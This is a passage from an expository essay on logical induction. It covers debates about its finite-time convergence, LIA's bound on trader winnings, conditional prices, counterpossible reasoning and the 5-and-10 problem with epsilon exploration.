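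He thought LIA's numbered list of traders resembled the list of fractions. Kosoy saw two differences. Proving that the list of fractions converges is trivial, but it took work to show that there are computable prices no fast trader can exploit. Kosoy also found the list of fractions contrived, unlike the construction of a forecaster, but allowed that this was subjective.

The difficulty of the proof is a good reason to value the result as mathematics, but it has no bearing on how soon the prices become good. Kosoy's stronger point is that LIA balances the traders against one another instead of trying them in turn. But this is a merit of the construction, and an algorithm could go without it for any finite period and still satisfy the criterion. Rob made the same distinction. He thought that merging traders into one might lead to good practical algorithms, but said that seeing the theorems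 after the construction would not have made him more optimistic about it.

Another participant shared the worry about asymptotic results and drew an analogy with complexity theory. An algorithm that takes n^12 steps on an input of size n is useless in practice (an input of size 100 needs 10^24 steps), but it is encouraging because people often find faster versions. Nobody takes an exponential-time algorithm as a sign that a problem is practically solvable when the problem is known to have no polynomial-time algorithm. He likened logical induction to the second case, with computability in place of speed, because no program can calculate how long its prices take to settle.

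### Stopping the list at trader N

To illustrate the objection, Rob imagines changing LIA so that it stops adding traders after number 3↑↑↑3, which is a tower of exponents (3 to the power 3 to the power 3 and so on) more than seven trillion levels high. Infinitely many traders then never enter the market, so the proof that no fast trader exploits the prices no longer applies, and the theorems that rely on it lose their support. But trader k joins only on day k, so the altered program produces exactly the same prices as the original up to day 3↑↑↑3, and no user will ever see a difference.

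Kosoy denied that this does much damage. The shortened version keeps its guarantee against every trader up to the cutoff, and a particular result needs only a few traders. For example, one trader is enough to show that the prices of one sequence of theorems come within 0.01 of 1. If that trader comes before the cutoff, the result still holds. Rob replied that the theorems in the paper cover infinitely many such cases and the shortened version keeps only finitely many, so in a sense it loses almost all of them. One would have "to go back to the blackboard" to find out what remained.

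Both statements are correct, and together they support Rob's case more than Kosoy's. If the shortened list preserves everything of practical interest, then the practical value of LIA's prices comes from the traders near the front of the list and the way LIA combines them, not from the requirement that every trader eventually be included. Yet this requirement separates a logical inductor from other computable prices. The doctored market above meets the criterion even though its prices are worthless for a billion days. The proof no longer covers the shortened LIA, whose prices are as good as the original's for longer than the universe will last.

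### Whether anyone could ask for more

Kosoy's main defence was that convergence here cannot and should not be uniform. Ordinary Bayesian inference has the same limitation. If one hypothesis predicts that a sequence of bits is all 0s, and another predicts 0s until the billionth bit and 1s from then on, no method can tell them apart before the billionth bit. When evidence arrives gradually, as in the tosses of a slightly biased coin, a Bayesian also takes longer to accept a true hypothesis with a very low prior probability. People, too, take longer to notice a complicated pattern than a simple one.

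For logical induction in particular, the participant who had defended the power of single traders argued that a uniform limit is impossible. His example was a question about three consecutive digits of π at a position too distant for anyone to compute. Exactly one of the 1,000 possible answers is true and nothing favours any of them, so a sensible market prices each at about 0.001 dollars. One trader in the list of all fast traders has the right answer written into its program. It pays 0.001 dollars for a share worth 1 dollar and multiplies its stake by a thousand. With six digits, another trader multiplies its stake by a million. Such traders exist for every question of this kind, so there can be no day after which no trader can, say, double its money. He concluded that a trader's profit does not always mean the market has made a mistake.

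Rob granted the difficulty but blamed the framework for it. Garrabrant and colleagues chose the class of traders and the notion of exploitation themselves rather than adopting established concepts. If those choices allow a weak result but not the obvious stronger one, he argued, then perhaps the framework models the problem at the wrong level of "resolution".

The impossibility argument shows that no single date can work for all traders, but it doesn't show that the dates must be unknown. A theory could specify a waiting time for each trader, with longer waits for more obscure traders. Kosoy's other comparison is with a method that does this.

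### Structural risk minimisation

Structural risk minimisation is a technique from statistical learning theory, set out at length in Vladimir Vapnik's 1998 book. A polynomial of high degree can pass through every point in a small data set and still predict new points badly, while a straight line may miss a real bend. The technique arranges the candidate curves in nested classes, such as polynomials of degree at most 1, then at most 2. For each class it adds the error on the data to a penalty that grows with the class's VC dimension, and it picks the class with the smallest total, so the data determine the degree.

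Kosoy said that logical induction has the same form, with infinitely many candidates in some order and those further down taking longer to learn. Rob answered that the order matters enormously and that Vapnik's is a good one. Any other order of the classes would do equally well in the limit, because every class turns up eventually, but in practice the technique works because the increasing order puts a suitable class early enough to find. He added that one could even say it succeeds by letting its user avoid counting up to infinity. LIA's list of traders has no such order, and the paper's theorems must hold even if an adversary has filled the early places with nonsensical strategies.

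Kosoy replied that nothing is special about Vapnik's order either. Any list of hypotheses can be turned into a sequence of classes, where the first class contains the first hypothesis, the second contains the first two, and so on. Each class contains the one before, so the VC dimension never decreases and the technique applies. It will find good hypotheses quickly only if they come early in the list. With polynomials they often do, because many real-world relationships are smooth, but that is a belief about the world that the user brings to the problem.

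Kosoy seems to be right about where the order comes from. The mathematics gives a penalty for complicated classes, but we have to assume that a simple class contains a good answer. The same could be true of LIA if someone ordered its traders by program length, as Kosoy suggested. Rob was interested in what such an order would achieve, and thought that results about a particular good order would determine whether methods like LIA work in practice.

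However, the comparison also brings out what the criterion lacks. Give the kth hypothesis in any list a weight of 2^(-k). A standard argument then shows that, with probability at least 95 per cent, no hypothesis has a true error that exceeds its error on m random examples by more than

√((k ln 2 + ln 20) / 2m),

where k is the hypothesis's place in the list. To bring this margin down to 0.1 takes about 500 examples for the tenth hypothesis and about 35,000 for the thousandth. The convergence is not uniform, since hypotheses further down need more data, and the list may be in any order. But anyone can calculate how much data a given hypothesis needs. For a trader in a given place, the logical induction criterion offers no such calculation, and neither does the ceiling on what a trader can win from LIA.

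Kosoy conceded that there is "a relevant sense" in which the property is too weak on its own. He valued it as a first step and expected the construction to have stronger properties that nobody had yet formulated. Rob was not pessimistic about some faster relative of LIA with a good order of traders, but he expected any success to have reasons beyond the criterion. He thought the criterion might serve at most as a sanity check, and he doubted even that, because a method that performs well at finite times might have to fail in some of the ways the criterion forbids.

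A later result gives that doubt some support. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* considers a market that publishes a logical inductor's limit prices P_∞ from the first day and never changes them. Some trader can exploit this market, even though a logical inductor's own prices converge to the same values. The fixed prices obey the laws of probability, so no trader can profit from them in every world, and the profit must come from worlds that they treat as too improbable. The post takes this as a sign that the criterion is too strong, since it seems to restrict how prices approach their limit rather than what that limit is. This is compatible with Rob's complaint, because the restriction applies to the whole infinite path, and any finite part of the path can still be arbitrarily bad.

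## What is known about behaviour at finite times

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if two markets publish the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. In their example, someone changes all of a logical inductor's prices on the 23rd day to 0, and the result is still a logical inductor.

The proof must handle traders whose later trades depend on the altered prices. Each day, for example, a trader might buy shares of a sentence in a quantity equal to its day 1 price. Changing that price from 0.5 to 0 would stop the trader from trading altogether. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore rewrite the trader, replacing every reference to an altered price with the original number. The rewritten trader needs only a finite table of these numbers, so it is still fast, and after the altered days it makes exactly the trades that the original trader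 made in the original market. The two traders' worth differs by at most a fixed amount, so if the original trader exploits the original market, the rewritten one exploits the altered market.

The theorem is useful in other proofs. The price of φ conditional on ψ is a ratio whose denominator, the price of ψ, may be 0 on some early days. If ψ is consistent with the base theory, this happens on only finitely many days, so a proof can replace those prices. But the theorem also means that a logical inductor may break Cromwell's rule, Dennis Lindley's advice never to give probability 0 or 1 to anything that logic leaves open. Non-dogmatism applies only in the limit, so on a given day a logical inductor could assign probability 1 to the claim that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four.

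### Why no program can compute the waiting time

Bad early prices would matter less if a user could find out when they end. A participant in the forum debate about Rob's essay gave a short argument that, for any logical inductor, no computable function returns, for every sentence φ, a day on which the price of φ is within 0.25 of its limit.

Suppose a computable function w gives, for each sentence φ, a day w(φ) on which the price of φ is within 0.25 of its limit. Let S be the set of sentences φ whose price on day w(φ) is above 0.5. A theorem has a limit price of 1, so its price on that day is at least 0.75 and it is in S. A refuted sentence has a limit price of 0, so its price on that day is at most 0.25 and it is not in S. Independent sentences may or may not be in S. Since w and the prices are computable, S is a computable set that contains every theorem and no refuted sentence.

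No such set exists for any base theory strong enough to reason about programs. By a standard result in computability theory, a program can have access to its own text. So for any candidate set S, there is a program Q that looks up whether the sentence "Q outputs 1" is in S, then outputs 0 if it is and 1 if it isn't. If the sentence is in S, Q outputs 0, and the base theory can refute the sentence by running Q, so it should not have been in S. If the sentence is not in S, Q outputs 1, so the sentence is a theorem and should have been in S.

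The same program shows how a rule such as "wait until day 10^L, where L is the length of the sentence" can fail. Q calculates that day for its own sentence, runs the inductor up to it, and outputs 0 if the price is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise, so the price on that day is wrong by at least 0.5. Q is contrived, but it is not much longer than the inductor itself.

This argument uses only two facts about the prices, that they are computable and that they converge to 1 for theorems and 0 for refuted sentences. It therefore applies to every computable method with these limits, including the simple one that waits for proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a related result that depends more closely on logical induction. They showed that no computable function can take a theorem φ and a margin ε and return a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε, even if it may return any day for sentences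 that are not theorems. With such a function, a program could decide whether any φ is a theorem by searching in parallel for a proof of φ and for a margin ε and a day, after the one the function returns, when the price is at or below 1 − ε. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it is not, only the second does, because non-dogmatism keeps the limit price below 1. The function therefore cannot be computable, since no program can decide theoremhood for a theory this strong.

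A computable reasoner that is non-dogmatic, meaning that it stays uncertain about independent sentences, must have unpredictable delays on theorems. Without this condition, the delays can be avoided. A program that prices every sentence at 1 until the deductive process refutes it prices all theorems correctly from the first day, but it is also certain of every independent sentence.

The forum participant concluded that if nobody can know when a price is close to its limit, prices at finite times need some other guarantee to be taken seriously. The theorems on calibration and pseudorandom sequences offer such guarantees, but they too hold only "eventually", in the same sense that prices eventually converge. He compared an efficient version of logical induction to a randomised algorithm that runs fast and is right barely more than half the time. A majority vote over enough runs would give the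 correct answer, but if the advantage over guessing is only 2^(-100), this would take around 10^60 runs, which is infeasible even though each run is fast.

The results above show that no rule works for all sentences at once, but one may still work for a restricted class. Any such rule would have to come from studying a particular algorithm, not from the logical induction criterion alone, because a logical inductor still satisfies the criterion if its prices on the first billion days are replaced with arbitrary ones.

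### The ceiling on winnings in LIA

LIA obeys a limit that the criterion does not impose, the ceiling of 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars on what trader k's copy with a budget of b dollars can gain. For the tenth trader with a budget of 1 dollar, the ceiling is 3 × 2^11 = 6,144 dollars. (A closer count halves it. If the trader never comes near to losing a dollar, its copies with larger budgets make the same trades, and their weights add up.)

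Suppose trader 10 profits from swings in the price of a single sentence. It starts buying when the price falls below 0.45 and owns one full share by 0.44. It starts selling when the price rises above 0.55 and has sold the share by 0.56. Each swing from below 0.44 to above 0.56 earns it at least ten cents, and it never risks more than 45 cents. From day 10 onwards, LIA's price for that sentence therefore makes fewer than 61,440 such swings. This is a quantitative version of the convergence theorem, but it does not limit when the swings occur. Each swing takes at least two days, so they could all be over within about 340 years, or a trillion years could pass between one swing and the next.

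The ceiling also limits how bad LIA's prices can be on day 23. Suppose trader 10 instead buys up to 6,145 shares of a sentence φ. It buys none at a price of 1/6,145 or more, and buys all its remaining shares at 1/12,290 or less, so it spends less than 1 dollar. If LIA priced φ at 0 on day 23, the trader would own all 6,145 shares, and in a plausible world where φ is true it would have gained more than 6,144 dollars, which is impossible. So from day 10 until the deductive process refutes φ, the price of φ must stay above 1/12,290, or about 0.00008. This floor is very low, but it holds on every one of those days, whereas no consequence of the criterion is guaranteed to hold on every day.

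### When the ceiling gives dates

LIA does better still when a trade is certain to profit on the day it is made. A trader that corrects the prices of φ and ¬φ when they don't add up to 1 takes no risk, so it can raise its stakes at any rate. Suppose the sum of the prices differs from 1 by g on day n, and trader 10 buys 2^n × g shares of each sentence (or sells them, if the prices add up to more than 1). Writing 2^n takes only about n binary digits, so the trader is still fast. It earns 2^n × g² that day, which must be less than 6,144 dollars. The gap must therefore be below 0.31 on day 16 and below a quarter of a cent on day 30. If the trader does this on each day n for the first n sentences in some list, all thirty gaps are that small on day 30.

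The same argument applies to theorems that have already been proved. Once the deductive process has listed φ, a share of φ is worth 1 dollar in every plausible world, and a trader that has found φ on the list can buy 2^n × (1 − p) shares at price p without risk. The price must then be within a quarter of a cent of 1 dollar by day 30 or when the trader finds φ on the list, whichever is later. This is consistent with the uncomputable waiting times, because no program can calculate from φ alone when a proof will appear.

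Rob is still correct that we can't infer anything about an algorithm's behaviour at finite times just from knowing that it is a logical inductor. For LIA specifically, however, anyone who knows a trader's place in the algorithm's list can calculate when LIA's prices will respect simple logical relations and catch up with known proofs.

Both achievements are modest, since a program that checks the list of theorems and does a little propositional logic could match them. Logical induction is appealing because it prices theorems well before they are proved, but the upper bound is much less helpful for those early prices.

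### Counting errors before the proofs arrive

Suppose a fast program generates theorems and LIA keeps pricing them at 0.90 or less before they are proved. A trader with place 10 and a budget of 1 dollar can never be worth as much as 6,145 dollars, counting the original dollar. If it buys one share each time and waits for the proof before betting again, it makes at least ten cents per error. At ten cents each, it could do this 61,000 times before reaching that limit. If it instead stakes nine tenths of its worth on each bet, still waiting for each proof, each correct bet multiplies its worth by at least 1.1, because at a price of 0.90 a worth of 1 dollar buys one share and leaves ten cents over. Since 1.1 to the power 92 is more than 6,145, the trader can profit from at most 91 such errors.

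The ceiling in dollars doubles with each step down the list, but for a trader that reinvests, the ceiling on the number of errors rises by only about seven. The theory of online learning has the same pattern. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) places Solomonoff's predictor in a part of that field called prediction with expert advice. A forecaster there takes a weighted average of many experts' probabilities, in which expert i has starting weight w. This average assigns the actual sequence of outcomes at least w times the probability that expert i assigned it. Measured by the logarithm of the probability, the forecaster's total error therefore exceeds the expert's by at most ln(1/w), at every moment and for every sequence. With w = 2^(-11), that is about 7.6.

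Solomonoff's predictor has a bound of the same form. Suppose a k-bit program generates a sequence, and let the predictor's error on each bit be one minus the probability it had given to that bit. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) recounts that the errors over the whole sequence add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. For a 20-bit program, this is about 14 plus the constant.

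Kosoy derived a similar bound for his own forecaster during the forum debate by tracking the finite terms in his existence proof. The starting weight of each gambler (his word for a trader) appears in the denominator, so a gambler far down the list can win many bets before the forecaster catches up. He described this as something like a bound on the number of mistakes, not on the time of convergence. The participant who had defended the power of single traders made the same observation about LIA. In his version, a trader can multiply its wealth by at most a fixed factor that depends on its starting wealth.

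Logical induction lacks the prompt feedback of online learning. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and Solomonoff's predictor is given each bit before it has to predict the next. A trader betting on unproved theorems may wait a very long time. In a sequence where the nth claim is settled on day 2^n, a reinvesting trader that makes its first bet on day 20 gets its money on day 1,048,576. If it then bets on that day's claim, it must wait until day 2^1,048,576, a number with more than 315,000 digits. It has therefore bet on only one of the first million claims, and the limit of 91 errors applies only to claims on which it bet.

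Spreading the money across more claims doesn't solve the problem. If the trader divides its dollar among all of the million or so claims priced at 0.90, it will have gained about eleven cents when the last proof arrives. That is far below the ceiling of 6,144 dollars, so LIA could price every one of those claims at 0.90 without violating the bound. A larger budget allows larger bets, but each extra dollar doubles the ceiling. For theorems whose proofs take exponentially long to arrive, which are the paper's most impressive examples, the winnings bound therefore barely restricts prices over any period that matters. It excludes only extreme errors, such as pricing a claim at less than one part in several thousand.

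A trader has one advantage over Solomonoff's hypotheses: it can bet on some outcomes and ignore the rest. Suppose every even bit in a sequence copies the odd bit before it, while the odd bits follow no pattern. No program in Solomonoff's mixture predicts the even bits alone, and it is not obvious how fast the predictor learns to copy. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* gives upper bounds on the rate. It also notes that an earlier proof that the predictor learns at all relied on a private communication, and that no public version of it could be found. In a market with prompt feedback, a trader could bet on only the even bits, and the ceiling would directly limit the errors on those bits.

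### Weighting traders by program length

All these figures assume a place in the list for the trader, and tenth is optimistic. If LIA listed programs in order of length, a 20-bit program would come after the millionth place, because about a million programs are shorter. With weights that halve at every place, the ceiling on its profit, in dollars, would be a number with more than 315,000 digits. Even if it reinvested its winnings, it could profit from about 7.6 million ten-cent errors before reaching that ceiling.

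Kosoy proposed giving each trader a weight of 2^(-L), where L is the length of its program in bits. (No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1.) The ceiling then becomes 3 × 2^(L+b). For a 20-bit program with a budget of 1 dollar, the ceiling is about 6.3 million dollars, and the number of ten-cent errors from which a reinvesting trader can profit falls from 7.6 million to 164. Sorting the list by length is therefore not enough, because the weights must also depend on length.

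Program length depends on the programming language. Translating a program into another language adds a fixed number of bits, so a 10-bit translator raises the ceiling by a factor of up to 1,024 and allows about 73 more errors. Changing the language has a similarly limited effect on Solomonoff's predictor. Kosoy did not know whether versions of LIA based on different languages would produce similar prices. He pointed out that translation also changes how long programs run, which matters when every trader has a time limit.

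In LIA, the millionth trader does nothing until day one million, whatever its weight. One could instead admit every program of up to n bits on day n. A 20-bit program would then start on day 20, but the algorithm would have to run about two million traders that day instead of 20. By day 100 it would have to run more than 10^30.

### Running time against convergence

That is one example of a general trade-off between how long each day's prices take to compute and how soon they become good. Garrabrant and colleagues named this trade-off as a source of open problems but did not try to quantify it. They designed LIA for clear proofs, and its running time isn't well defined until the order in which it lists traders and the order in which MarketMaker tries prices are specified.

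MarketMaker's search for prices would require an enormous amount of computation whatever order it tried the candidates in. For each candidate list of prices, it checks TradingFirm's gain under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that the firm trades. With 300 sentences, checking a single candidate involves about 2 × 10^90 assignments. "Logical Induction" concedes that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds".

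Counting in days can also mislead. According to a theorem in *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, if we keep only a logical inductor's prices for days 2^(2^n) and renumber them as day 1, day 2 and so on, we get a logical inductor against traders that may use exponential time. This works because by day N = 2^(2^n), a trader limited to polynomial time in N already has far more than 2^n steps available. The renumbered market appears to learn much faster, since its fifth day is the old market's day 4,294,967,296 and its sixth is about day 1.8 × 10^19, but it does no less computation to reach the same prices. A useful theorem about convergence would therefore have to give both the rate in days and the computation each day takes.

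As of October 2026, no result published since 2016 appears to give a convergence rate or a practical running time for a logical inductor, either for sentences in general or for a useful class of unproved ones. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey that invites mathematicians to work on open problems, still introduces logical induction through the original model of a market where prices are set daily and theorems appear gradually.

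## Conditional probabilities and sentences that turn out false

The conditional probability of φ given ψ is the probability that φ holds in the cases where ψ holds. Ordinary probability theory calculates it by dividing the probability of "φ and ψ" by the probability of ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly define the conditional price P_n(φ | ψ) as P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ) if the price of "φ and ψ" is lower than the price of ψ, and as 1 otherwise.

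The cap at 1 is necessary because prices on any particular day may break the laws of probability. In the paper's example, the inductor takes more than 17 days to learn how "and" works for φ and ψ, and on day 17 it prices "φ and ψ" at 0.12 and ψ at 0.01. Dividing the first price by the second gives a conditional probability of 12 for φ given ψ. In the paper's words, this "doesn't exactly induce confidence" in conditional prices. A trader can profit from the mistake by selling a share of "φ and ψ" for 0.12 and buying a share of ψ for 0.01. Since ψ is true whenever "φ and ψ" is, the trader keeps at least 0.11 in every plausible world. Such errors must therefore shrink towards zero.

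When ψ has a price of 0, the definition sets the conditional price of every sentence to 1, including both φ and its negation. Garrabrant and colleagues call this non-standard but convenient, and suggest that readers can justify it by the principle of explosion, that anything follows from a contradiction. But a price of 0 does not always indicate a contradiction, since LIA also assigns it to every sentence it has not yet reached.

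### Bets that count only if ψ is true

A trader can use ordinary shares to bet on φ in such a way that the bet counts only if ψ is true. Suppose ψ costs 0.20 and "φ and ψ" costs 0.15, so the conditional price of φ is 0.75. The trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" for 0.15 and sells three quarters of a share of ψ, which also comes to 0.15, so the trade costs nothing. There are three possible results:

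| | Value of the share bought | Owed on the shares sold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ and φ both true | 1.00 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| ψ true, φ false | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| ψ false | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A conditional contract is a combination of trades with the same gains and losses as buying a share of φ, for example at 0.75, and getting the money back if ψ turns out false.

Garrabrant and colleagues use conditional contracts to prove their main theorem about conditional prices: if the prices P_n form a logical inductor over a base theory Γ, then the conditional prices P_n(· | ψ) form a logical inductor over Γ with ψ added as an axiom. If a fast trader could exploit the conditional prices, a second trader could copy each of the first trader's orders as a conditional contract at the original prices. The second trader would do about as well as the first in worlds where ψ is true, and would gain and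 lose nothing in worlds where ψ is false. It would therefore exploit the original prices, which is impossible because they form a logical inductor.

The cap complicates the copying because the ratio of prices can exceed 1. If φ∧ψ is priced at 0.12 and ψ at 0.01, a conditional contract on φ would cost 12 dollars for a share worth at most 1. The second trader therefore stops buying when the ratio rises above 1. It misses no profit, because the trader it copies is then paying a dollar for a share that can never be worth more. The copying also requires dividing by the price of ψ, but if Γ does not refute ψ, this price is 0 on at most finitely many days, and the proof can replace the prices on those days.

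When ψ is consistent with Γ, the theorem is powerful, because everything proved about logical inductors then applies to the conditional prices too. For example, if a fast program lists consequences of Γ and ψ together, the conditional price of the nth consequence on day n tends to 1, even if Γ alone proves none of them. The theorem also covers infinitely many conditions, added one per day. Someone could start with an inductor that assumes nothing but logic and turn it into an inductor for Peano arithmetic by conditioning on the axioms one at a time. (Conditioning might also let a reasoner take in facts that it has observed.)

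The condition can even be false. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then the sentence ψ, "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", is false, but Peano arithmetic cannot refute it. Conditional on ψ, the price of "some proof ends in a contradiction" tends to 1. But the conditional price on day n of "no proof of 2^n or fewer symbols ends in a contradiction" also tends to 1, because Peano arithmetic proves each of these sentences. The conditional prices thus describe a consistent situation in which some proof ends in a contradiction, but every such proof is longer than 2^n symbols for each n.

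### When the base theory refutes ψ

The theorem's wording allows ψ to be a refuted sentence. Γ together with ψ is then inconsistent, and the theorem still holds, but for a trivial reason given in its proof. A deductive process for an inconsistent theory eventually lists sentences that contradict one another by propositional logic alone, and from that day on there are no plausible worlds. Before then, a trader has traded only finitely many sentences, so its holdings can have only finitely many different values. Its net worth over all days and all plausible worlds has a maximum, and it therefore cannot exploit the market.

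So every computable sequence of prices is a logical inductor over an inconsistent theory, even one that prices every sentence at 0.5 forever. The theorem therefore puts no constraint on the conditional prices once ψ is refuted. Neither do the other theorems about logical inductors, since they assume a consistent theory.

The limit prices don't determine the probability of φ given ψ either if Γ refutes ψ, because the prices of ψ and of "φ and ψ" both tend to 0, and 0/0 could be anything. For example, we can build two markets from the same logical inductor by changing two of its prices every day after the negation of ψ appears on the list of theorems. In both markets, we set the price of ψ to a tiny positive amount e_n, which shrinks toward 0 every day. We set the price of "φ and ψ" to three quarters of e_n in the first market and one quarter of e_n in the second. The two markets have the same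 limit price for every sentence, but once the changes begin, the probability of φ given ψ is 3/4 in the first and 1/4 in the second.

Both markets are still logical inductors, provided that e_n shrinks fast enough. An e_n of 2^(-n) would shrink too slowly, because a trader could sell 2^n shares of ψ each day and collect a dollar a day without risk. But a fast trader has to write out each day's formula in polynomial time, which limits how quickly its orders can grow. If e_n shrinks faster than any fast trader's orders can grow, any such trader can gain only a finite amount from the altered prices.

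Conditional prices on finite days can't always replace the limit prices, because they may never converge. A logical inductor need not price ψ at exactly 0 on any day, so we can calculate the probability of φ given ψ each day. But suppose ψ has price e_n on day n, and we set the price of "φ and ψ" to three quarters of e_n on odd days and one quarter of e_n on even days. The conditional price then alternates between 3/4 and 1/4 forever, and the market is still a logical inductor.

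### Fermat's last theorem, before and after the proof

Philosophers call a question about what would follow from an impossible premise "counterpossible". Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of asking a mathematician what would be true if Fermat's last theorem were false. In 1993, the mathematician would have answered that non-modular elliptic curves would exist, though many mathematicians believed there were none. The theorem was proved in 1994, so by the principle of explosion, its falsity now implies that 1=2 and that the square root of 2 is rational. The 1993 answer seems more sensible, and mathematicians rely on answers like it whenever they try to prove a conjecture by working out what would follow if it were false.

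"Logical Induction" gives some reason to hope that a logical inductor would answer as one might have in 1993. Until the deductive process rules out the worlds in which Fermat's last theorem is false, the prices have to allow for them, and if the proof takes a long time to appear, those prices are probably reasonable. But the paper has no theorem guaranteeing this, because the limit price of "Fermat's last theorem is false" is 0.

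This hope has more support when the premise belongs to a sequence of similar premises, some of which are true. Let ψ_n be "the digit of π at position Ack(n, n) is a 7" and let φ_n be "the next digit is even". If no efficient rule can predict these digits, the price of ψ_n on day n tends to 0.1 and the price of "φ_n and ψ_n" tends to 0.05, so the conditional price of φ_n tends to 0.5, which is sensible. About nine in ten of these premises are false, and the base theory will eventually refute them. The inductor gives sensible answers even for the false ones because it cannot yet tell them apart from the true ones, and traders win or lose money on bets conditional on the true ones.

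Fermat's last theorem is a single sentence, so this argument does not apply to it directly, but LIA's ceiling on winnings gives a partial guarantee. Mathematicians already knew in 1993 that a counterexample to the theorem would produce a non-modular elliptic curve. If this implication is on LIA's list of theorems, a share of "Fermat's last theorem is false and a non-modular curve exists" is worth the same in every plausible world as a share of "Fermat's last theorem is false". A trader can then profit without risk from any gap between their prices, just as it can when the prices of φ and ¬φ don't add up to 1. If that trader is tenth on the list of traders, the ceiling keeps the gap below 0.000075 on day 40.

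If "Fermat's last theorem is false" has a price of 0.01 that day, the conditional price of a non-modular curve must be above 0.99. A similar trader keeps the price of "Fermat's last theorem is false and 1=2" below 0.000075, so the conditional price of 1=2 is below 0.01. LIA therefore gives the 1993 answer while the question is open, at least for consequences that are already proved. Once the deductive process lists the proof of Fermat's last theorem, the price of "Fermat's last theorem is false" also falls below 0.000075 or so. Errors that were small compared with 0.01 can now be as large as the price, so the conditional price can be anything from 0 to 1.

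### The 5-and-10 problem

Impossible premises also arise when a program makes decisions. To compare its options, a deterministic program has to evaluate what would happen if it chose each one, but it will choose only one of them. The premise is false for all the others, and anyone can prove this by running the program.

Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) shows how this can go wrong. On each day n, an agent takes an amount A_n, either 5 dollars or 10 dollars. Its utility is U_n = A_n/10, so it gets 0.5 for taking the 5 and 1 for taking the 10. The agent uses a logical inductor to calculate its expected utility conditional on each choice, and takes the 5 only if that choice has the higher expected utility.

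The agent calculates expected utility from prices conditional on "A_n = 5" or "A_n = 10". With a precision of ten steps, for example, the expected utility is the average of the conditional prices of "U_n is above 0", "U_n is above 0.1", and so on up to "U_n is above 0.9". The precision increases by one step each day.

Garrabrant describes a logical inductor with which the agent ends up always taking the 5, even though the rule connecting choice and utility is so simple that one would expect the agent to learn to take the 10. The construction resembles LIA, except that one trader starts with most of the wealth. (In LIA, the first trader on the list already has half the total weight.) The wealthy trader spends its money on conditional contracts until the expected utility is about 0.5 given that the agent takes the 5 and about 0 given that it takes the 10, so the agent takes the 5.

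The trader's bets about taking the 5 were accurate, so they lose nothing. Its bets about taking the 10 were wrong, but the agent didn't take the 10, so those contracts are void. The trader still has all its money and can do the same the next day. If it had sold 100 contracts on the agent's utility at a conditional price of 0.01, it would lose 99 dollars if the agent took the 10, but its own bets ensure that the agent never does. Another trader who knows that the 10 is worth more can buy the underpriced contracts every day, but they never pay out.

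(The construction assumes that the deductive process works out each day's choice and utility before the next day's trading. If it is slower, the trader can play the same trick on a sparser set of days.)

A similar problem affects agents that choose by searching for proofs. Such an agent might prove that if it takes the 10, it gets nothing, and so take the 5. The statement is then true because its premise, that the agent takes the 10, is false. The usual remedy is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't take some action immediately takes it. One commenter on Garrabrant's post, cousin_it, noted that an agent with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can determine whether any program will stop, does not need this rule. He concluded that the 5-and-10 problem might come from approximating an ideal reasoner rather than from the ideal itself.

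Garrabrant showed that some logical inductor misleads the agent, but not that most would. Sam Eisenstat, a researcher who replied to comments on the post, explained that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often consider the worst case, such as a hostile trader with enough wealth. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, but called this a difficult question. The example still shows that an agent can't rely on the logical induction criterion alone to get its conditional expectations right.

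### Repairing the prices

Eisenstat also suggested a fix for this particular example. Suppose the prices always obeyed propositional logic exactly, and every sentence already proved had a price of 1. Because "if A_n = 10, then U_n = 1" has a very short proof, "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" would have the same price as "A_n = 10". As long as that price was above 0, the conditional probability of getting a utility of 1 by taking the 10 would be 1, however much money the hostile trader had.

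However, he considered the 5-and-10 problem only an illustration. An agent needs logical induction when it cannot prove in time what each action would lead to and has to generalise from past cases. His repair does not help in those cases, because no proof constrains the prices.

Another commenter, William_S, proposed that whenever the agent faces a decision, the inductor could add traders with enough money to keep the probability of each action above some minimum ε. He hoped this would make the hostile trader lose its wealth. Eisenstat replied that it would not, because conditional contracts are void unless the agent takes the action. If A_n is 5, a contract conditional on "A_n = 10" pays nothing, whether the price of "A_n = 10" was 0.001 or 0.05.

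The proposal has another problem. If the agent always takes the 5, then every sentence "A_n = 10" is refuted, and by provability induction the price of "A_n = 10" on day n must tend to 0 as n grows. A market that held this price at 0.05 would therefore not be a logical inductor.

### Taking every action sometimes

Garrabrant considers a more direct remedy called epsilon exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes each action whether or not it looks good. If the price of "A_n = 5" is below ε, the agent takes the 5. If the price of "A_n = 10" is below ε, it takes the 10. Otherwise, it compares expected utilities as before. The price of "A_n = 10" can no longer fall towards 0, because the agent would then take the 10 and make the sentence true. If the agent rarely takes the 10 by choice, the price settles near ε, and the agent takes the 10 on about an ε fraction of days, in a pattern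 that no fast trader can predict.

If ε is 0.01, the hostile trader's contracts come due about once every hundred days, and it has to pay. Traders who know the value of the 10 can now collect, so the criterion applies to the mistaken price. The agent then learns to take the 10, except on a proportion ε of days. More exactly, the "lower density" of taking the 5 is at most ε, which means that the proportion of 5s so far repeatedly falls to ε or arbitrarily close to it, but may rise above ε in between.

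Exploration is dangerous because some actions are disastrous. An agent that takes a disastrous action with probability 0.01 at each decision has about a 0.004 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without taking it. The agent could explore less often over time, for example with probability 1/n on day n. It would then explore a given action about 14 times in the first million days instead of 10,000 times, and still infinitely often in total, but a sufficiently bad action shouldn't be taken even once.

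Exploration is also impossible for many premises. An agent can occasionally take the 10, but it cannot make Fermat's last theorem false, so exploration does not help with counterpossible questions in mathematics.

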